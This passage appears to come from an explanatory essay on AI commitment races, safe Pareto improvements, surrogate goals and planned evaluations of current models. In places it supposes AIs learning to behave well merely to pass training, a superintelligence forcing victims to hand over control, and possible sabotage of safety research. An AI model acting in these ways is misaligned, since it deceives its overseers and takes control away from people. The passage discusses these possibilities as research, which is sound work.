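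Three days later, the author conceded that the exception for opponents who bound themselves without knowing of it was a flaw. The exception is a conditional commitment of the kind Kokotajlo had warned about. The author was replying to a commenter who explained differently why rocks lose. In the commenter's view, refusing a rock's demands punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If greedy agents often disguised themselves as rocks, others would start to suspect every rock and refuse its demands, and the disguise would stop working.

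The author allowed that this might better explain why commitment races end fairly, but was less certain that they do. The explanation requires a simple agent to be influenced by how a much more complex one would respond. This seemed impossible to the author at first, but later seemed possible because a complex mind may decide using simpler methods that a simple agent can imagine. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* still claims that its penalties can stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

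### A delay before commitments bind

If AIs will not slow down by themselves, a shared system might make them. The Boomerang protocol gives every commitment a trial period before it takes effect. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a trial period of one minute. After one second, Alice commits to daring. Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. In the ordinary game they would crash, but here both have time to find out that Alice was first.

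Before the minute is up, Alice and Bob each submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only Bob, who came second, may make his decision depend on Alice's. His safe choice is to withdraw unless she does, so she dares and he swerves. Neither can use the sealed decision to pressure the other early, because anyone who learns of it before the deadline can cancel the commitment.

The delay also gives them time to find a better deal. Suppose that if Alice dares and Bob swerves into a hedge, she gains 10 and he loses 20. Bob could offer to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1. An extra rule lets Alice make her withdrawal conditional on Bob keeping his word.

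The protocol needs a system that everyone trusts to record who committed when, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. Committing through the system must also use fewer resources or be more credible than committing outside it, or AIs will commit outside it to avoid the delay. The proposal's author considers this the hardest requirement. An agent might also evade the rules by announcing its decision and paying a reliable intermediary to submit it and keep the seal secret. The protocol still rewards whoever commits first by the clock, so one short race remains at the start. It doesn't help agents that cannot communicate, or AIs that fixed their demands years before they met.

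### Defences against exploitation

Kokotajlo's later replies to Dai are more hopeful than his original post. He accepted that there may be no simple decision theory that does well among many different agents who learn about each other and modify themselves, and that most people might do better there than any such theory. So he suggested looking at less tidy ways to make decisions, such as imagining a wise and virtuous person with good tools, a secure place to think and perhaps the ability to make copies of themselves.

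Kokotajlo also suggested an AI that maximises expected utility under a constraint against being exploited. The AI rejects an option if a classifier judges that choosing it would probably amount to being exploited. Opponents might look for forms of exploitation that the classifier misses. He thought this might not be a hard problem, because the classifier could also object to anything that looked like the result of such a search. The AI could revise the classifier as its moral reasoning improved, as long as it also applied the classifier to that reasoning.

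DiGiovanni doubted that the constraint would work reliably, because an opponent may adopt a fixed rule of its own against being fair. He doubted the fair policy for the same reason. Kokotajlo replied that such an opponent wouldn't be exploiting anyone, because it would gain nothing by carrying out its threats, but he agreed that its victim could still suffer badly.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. A man on a desert island enslaves his only companion by threatening to blow them both up. The companion frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, which removes any reason to threaten him. But the man forgets this for a moment and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The companion ignores him, and the man blows them both up. The value of such a defence depends on how many opponents will carry out threats that gain them nothing.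 DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo both expect few, but neither is confident enough to dismiss the problem.

Kokotajlo also proposed that, until an AI has found bargaining strategies with good properties, it should commit only to learning more and avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do. It could then become wiser without discovering threats too early. This is a better plan than committing at once or thinking about everything, and it fits his agreement with DiGiovanni that people can leave much of the choice of strategy to smarter AIs. But an AI has to adopt the plan before it has learned too much about its opponents, and it must recognise dangerous lines of thought before following them very far.

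History may help too, because people from different cultures have long had to find shared ideas of fairness that don't reward bullies. Kokotajlo added that few realistic agents will start out as narrow consequentialists unless someone builds them that way. If most agents resist exploitation, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and the others may gang up on it. An agent that understands commitment races therefore has a reason to stop being a consequentialist. He expects AIs to become far better at cooperating than people are, but he still called the problem one of his top priorities, perhaps the top one.

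### Learning from people

Dai found this too optimistic. He argued that people give in to baseless threats of hell and that governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. Most philosophers seem to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If AIs learn from people how to handle threats, or defer to people about it, they may be no better at it. They could even do worse, since future threats may be unlike any that human instincts evolved to handle.

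Kokotajlo answered that people are bad at this, but society mostly works. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He expected AIs with only human competence to squabble, perhaps fight now and then, and eventually set up a stable government. Dai thought the comparison understated the danger. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and worry about rebellion, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

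Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that defer to people would be about as good at this as the people they defer to. He thought this case accounted for a good share, perhaps most, of the probability that AI on Earth leads to a really nasty conflict. AIs that instead learn from people could in principle surpass them, depending on how they learn. The distinction matters for the plan of leaving commitment races to AIs, because if an AI defers to its overseers on the subject, they still have to solve the problem.

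Dai saw two ways to improve the odds. AI safety researchers seem to have better intuitions about these problems than most people, so they might influence which people AIs learn from or defer to. Alternatively, people might come to understand philosophical reasoning well enough for AIs to improve on human judgement, as his metaphilosophical approach requires. But he acknowledged that if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution, metaphilosophy is much less likely to have one.

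## Is there useful work that cannot wait for future AIs?

AIs may fail to solve commitment races in time, but it is worthwhile for people to work on them now only if the work changes something that better AIs, or ordinary AI safety research, would not have fixed anyway. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) sets out two conditions for work on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs) to make this kind of difference. It is the first of three posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs.

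Work on reducing AI conflict, separate from alignment work, could matter only if two conditions hold. First, AIs must sometimes fail to avoid conflict even when it harms them badly. Second, intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict. If aligned AIs avoided every war their overseers would reject, and nobody could influence misaligned ones, anyone worried about such wars should work on alignment instead. Even if both conditions hold, how much separate work matters depends on how likely and how destructive the conflicts are, which CLR did not try to estimate.

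### What better promises can fix

Some wars happen because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two AIs dispute ten units, and each would lose one unit in a war, whoever wins. The first AI knows it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 7 from fighting. The second thinks its own chance is 50% and expects 4, so it won't give up more than 6. They fight, although both would be better off with any deal that gave the first between 7 and 9.

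AIs may be much better than people at preventing conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could let its rival inspect a copy of it. In the paper's example, the rival would then learn the real odds of winning a conflict and make a better offer. Two AIs that don't trust each other to keep a treaty could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out. But adopting such tools may be risky while several AIs are gaining power quickly, and proving something about a complicated mind may take too much computation.

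Two other causes of conflict would remain even if AIs were perfectly honest and could bind themselves to any promise. One is a preference for conflict itself, such as spite. If each AI values the other's losses highly enough, there may be no deal that both prefer to war. The other is miscoordination, which includes the incompatible commitments of a commitment race. Two drivers in a game of Chicken who can bind themselves perfectly will still crash if both commit to driving straight. So the abilities that make AIs promising negotiators in general give less reason to be confident that they would handle commitment races well.

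### Wars the overseers would reject

An aligned AI should normally ask its overseers before it starts a war. It would fight a war that they would reject on reflection only if it either lacked some ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstood what they want, and consulting them also failed to prevent the mistake.

An AI may misunderstand how bad its overseers would consider a particular war, or how they would want it to think through a hard bargaining problem, which they may never have considered themselves. Asking the overseers won't help if a catastrophe has left them unable to intervene, or if AIs have unintentionally distorted what the overseers want, since the overseers may then approve something they would once have rejected. Nor will it help if developers have settled on a design that can't make or verify the necessary promises. So alignment isn't enough to prevent war, although it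 removes many of the ways one could start.

The argument that alignment is unnecessary depends on how training shapes preferences. If developers train two AIs side by side and keep whichever scores higher, each gains when the other does badly, so each may come to want its rival to fail, whatever else it wants. Developers could remove that pressure without knowing exactly what goals the AIs are acquiring, but they would have to do so before an AI learned to behave well merely to get through training.

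Trying to influence AIs that may end up misaligned is more promising against spite than against commitment races. CLR expects broad changes to an AI's preferences to survive misalignment more often than detailed lessons about bargaining, such as being careful about commitments. Commitment races, the part of the problem Kokotajlo described, may therefore be among the hardest parts to influence in misaligned AIs.

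### What to leave until later

In the third post, under the heading "Why not delegate work on conflict reduction?", the Center on Long-Term Risk accepted much of the case for waiting. It argued that aligned AI assistants could plausibly do the research far faster than people can now, so researchers should put off the questions that these assistants will probably be able to answer and concentrate on how to use them to reduce conflict.

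Some work still needs to be done early. The post proposed a manual telling overseers how to keep aligned AIs from locking in bad commitments before anyone has done the research. It might include instructions to avoid some lines of thought, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. AIs might also become misaligned before they can contribute much to the research, in which case there would be no helpful assistants to leave it to.

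DiGiovanni's 2023 answer to interstice gave more specific reasons why some of the work can't wait. He thought that commitment races might be unlike the problems early AIs had learned to reason on. He also thought developers might train an AI to follow the fair policy without adding any other protection, which would leave it with a commitment that fails against opponents who don't adapt. He wanted to know enough to advise against such decisions. This second reason is a strong reply to the objection, because a future AI, however intelligent, can't prevent a mistake that people make before it exists.

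Knowing how often rational AIs would end up in conflict would also help developers decide how cautious to be about deploying aligned AIs. At a minimum, developers could tell an aligned AI to be careful with difficult decision theory questions when it can't consult anyone. DiGiovanni added that making cooperative commitments credible might require an early start, though he was unsure how much this mattered.

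DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo later agreed that people can mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, but DiGiovanni added that people should make sure something like safe Pareto improvements is in place before it is too late. The proposal doesn't require anyone today to settle what is fair or which decision theory is right, the questions on which people have made the least progress.

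### Keeping the demands, changing the fight

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). SPIs are "safe" because nobody ends up worse off, whatever the agents' original strategies were. For example, two countries on the brink of war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each would have the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

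DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree. The first demands 50 per cent of the say over those values. The second demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Their demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

Now suppose each adds a clause that applies only if the other has added one. They make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, both try to take over without using doomsday devices. The first AI still hasn't accepted 20 per cent, and the second hasn't accepted 50. They may still fight, but less destructively.

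The clause is attractive because it doesn't require the AIs to agree on a fair division. If their demands do stay the same, it doesn't make a clash more likely or either AI easier to exploit. Graduated refusal, by contrast, depends on opponents responding sensibly to the penalty.

### Why an AI might refuse

Making a fight less destructive also makes greedy demands less risky. Suppose full control of the successor is worth 100 points, and an AI can take 50 for certain or demand 80, which it gets only if the other side gives in. If it would lose 100 points in a clash, demanding 80 is the better choice only when the other side gives in more than five times in six. If it would lose 10, that threshold falls to two times in three. An AI that expects the clause to apply may therefore raise its demand, and a rival that foresees this may refuse the clause.

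DiGiovanni considers two ways to reassure the rival. Under "participation independence", an AI demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not used SPIs. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its rival would not use them. An AI might ask every rival for 60 per cent because it expects most of them to use SPIs, but it would have asked for only 50 per cent from a rival it knew would not. This AI meets the first standard but fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is needed.

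A rival that refuses the clause might also bargain harder against an AI known to accept it. Two AIs that both accept the clause might still insist on different fallbacks, such as a takeover struggle and a lottery, which would recreate the original problem.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which none of this stops the AIs. They study games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before acting. The players choose what looks best given their possibly mistaken beliefs about each other.

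In one of their examples, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first side and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing. Each side may believe that the other's program will give in to one that always names the same slot. If both sides therefore submit a program that always names its own side's preferred slot, they fail to meet, even though the assistants can read each other's code.

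A renegotiation program first works out what the original programs would have done. If the result is wasteful, each side names a set of replacement outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other side's program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that they can't both improve on.

The main theorem describes which replacement outcomes a side can safely add to its set. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without making another worse off. Each side's floor is the larger of what it gets from the original result and what it gets from its own worst efficient outcome. A side can safely add any outcome that gives it at least its own floor and gives the other side exactly the other side's floor. In the example, both floors are 1, so the first assistant can add every outcome that gives the second side 1 and its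 own side at least 1. The second assistant does the same in reverse. Both assistants' additions include slot 3, so both sides get 1 instead of nothing.

The addition doesn't reward stubbornness, because it gives neither side more than that side could have had by giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each side does at least as well, by its own judgment, with the addition as without it. If both sides make the addition, each is guaranteed at least the efficient outcome that is worst for it.

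That guarantee can be modest. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Nicolas Macé and colleagues, explains the theorem with an example of two nations dividing a territory worth 100. In a war, each would lose 50. The worst efficient outcome for either nation is to let the other have everything, which leaves it with 0. The theorem therefore protects them from losing 50 each, but both may still end up with nothing when they could have shared 100. The guarantee cannot be stronger without further assumptions, because a nation that expects its rival to accept very poor terms has no reason to offer better ones.

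### Assumptions that a race could break

The theorem assumes that the players commit independently and can read each other's programs exactly. The first assumption may not hold in a commitment race, because an AI may try to announce its commitment early enough to influence its rival's. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the central argument holds without independent commitments, but that this needs checking.

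The players must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. That assumption seems reasonable if a rival would lose the fallback by demanding more. But a rival might look only at whether an AI uses SPIs, and demand more from any that does. The program in the 2024 paper has a related flaw. It offers its fallback even to a rival that renegotiates aggressively, so the rival has little to lose by doing so. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but he has not confirmed it formally.

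Exact verification is also difficult, because an AI has to check what its rival would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Clippy had the same problem with Friendly. Other kinds of promise may require less verification. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies SPIs that rely on promises whose violation others can detect afterwards. But detecting a violation afterwards helps little if it was a war that left nobody able to respond.

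The proofs make SPIs a good candidate for limiting the damage from a commitment race, but they give less reason to think that AIs already in a race would adopt SPIs.

### Losing the option

DiGiovanni considers the objection that his programme is unnecessary because, if SPIs are so good, any AI advanced enough to cause a catastrophe should use them without help. He agrees that AIs will probably do so by default. But he doesn't think it is overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or people might make a hasty commitment that rules SPIs out, which he calls "lock-out".

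A developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it could rule out a kind of SPI called a surrogate goal. For example, an AI could build a successor that also cares about a worthless statue, and that gives in to threats against the statue as readily as to threats against what the AI really values. If the statue is slightly easier for an enemy to destroy, the enemy will threaten it instead. If the enemy then carries out the threat, the AI loses nothing it originally cared about.

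If the developer's AI needs human approval to adopt a surrogate goal, it could never adopt one after a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve it. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception when it is impossible to reach any humans, and he considers the added risk of misalignment minimal. The exception relies on the AI to judge honestly that nobody is left to ask, but it would take almost no effort to write.

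The order of decisions may matter. If an AI adopts a surrogate goal first, its successor will set demands while caring about the threats they might provoke. If the AI fixes its demands first, knowing that any threats will later target the surrogate, it can make them recklessly. Its rivals may then refuse to threaten the surrogate instead of what the AI originally cared about. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if they come before every other bargaining commitment, and a later AI could not recover a missed opportunity, however intelligent it was.

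This is the strongest argument for acting early, because it requires only a small chance of a mistake that is easy to avoid and impossible to undo. The mistakes are still hypothetical, however. CLR plans to collect scenarios and turn them into a checklist for developers and AIs. DiGiovanni concedes that most of the danger may come from the general dynamics of commitment races, which would be much harder to influence, or from ignorance that better information about SPIs would correct.

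### Tests on current models

CLR wants to know whether current models already make such mistakes. The planned tests would check whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering SPIs, including when a user asks for one. They would also check whether it misdescribes SPIs, treats disputed questions about them as settled, or commits without gathering information it had time to gather. DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to others.

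He plans to look only for clear failures of reasoning, because a broader attempt to change how models bargain could do serious harm. For example, training a model to be more accommodating might make it easier to exploit. Even a successful test may provide little evidence about future AIs, and he expects clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the initial workflow and what DiGiovanni would count as a clear failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also posted a brief report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Very limited staff capacity was holding back the programme, so CLR set up a four-week course in August to train more people.

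For now, the evidence about models' understanding is mostly informal. In April 2026 DiGiovanni reported that models were "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some tasks. He thought the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly, so his impression is weak evidence about models even a year later.

### Research that is hard to check

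If models do improve, they could take over much of this research, including questions that DiGiovanni considers less urgent or harder for people to make progress on. One such question is how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use SPIs. CLR is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can hand over to models. Candidates include repairing faulty theoretical claims, proving results, and telling a serious objection from one that merely sounds convincing.

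The last of these may be the hardest to delegate. AI has recently proved major results in mathematics, and people or software can check a proof line by line. Nobody can check in the same way whether a definition captures what matters about bargaining, or whether an argument has overlooked something. An AI could therefore be extremely good at mathematics, and its overseers could still be unsure whether to trust its advice about commitments. DiGiovanni worries less about deliberate sabotage here than in other safety research, because SPIs are meant to benefit misaligned AIs too.

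He has also argued that being capable in areas with clear feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement about what would count as a catastrophic mistake. Suppose an AI commits itself to do whatever a wiser version of its present self would have wanted, and defines "wiser" using its present way of assigning probabilities. If it later concludes that this way was wrong, it is still bound by the old definition. Asking more copies of itself to reflect wouldn't help if they all started from the same assumption.

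DiGiovanni concludes that people can't hand over all such questions to AIs, because the first AIs to receive them need suitable attitudes from the start. He leaves open how many of the questions people would have to work through themselves to give the AIs those attitudes.
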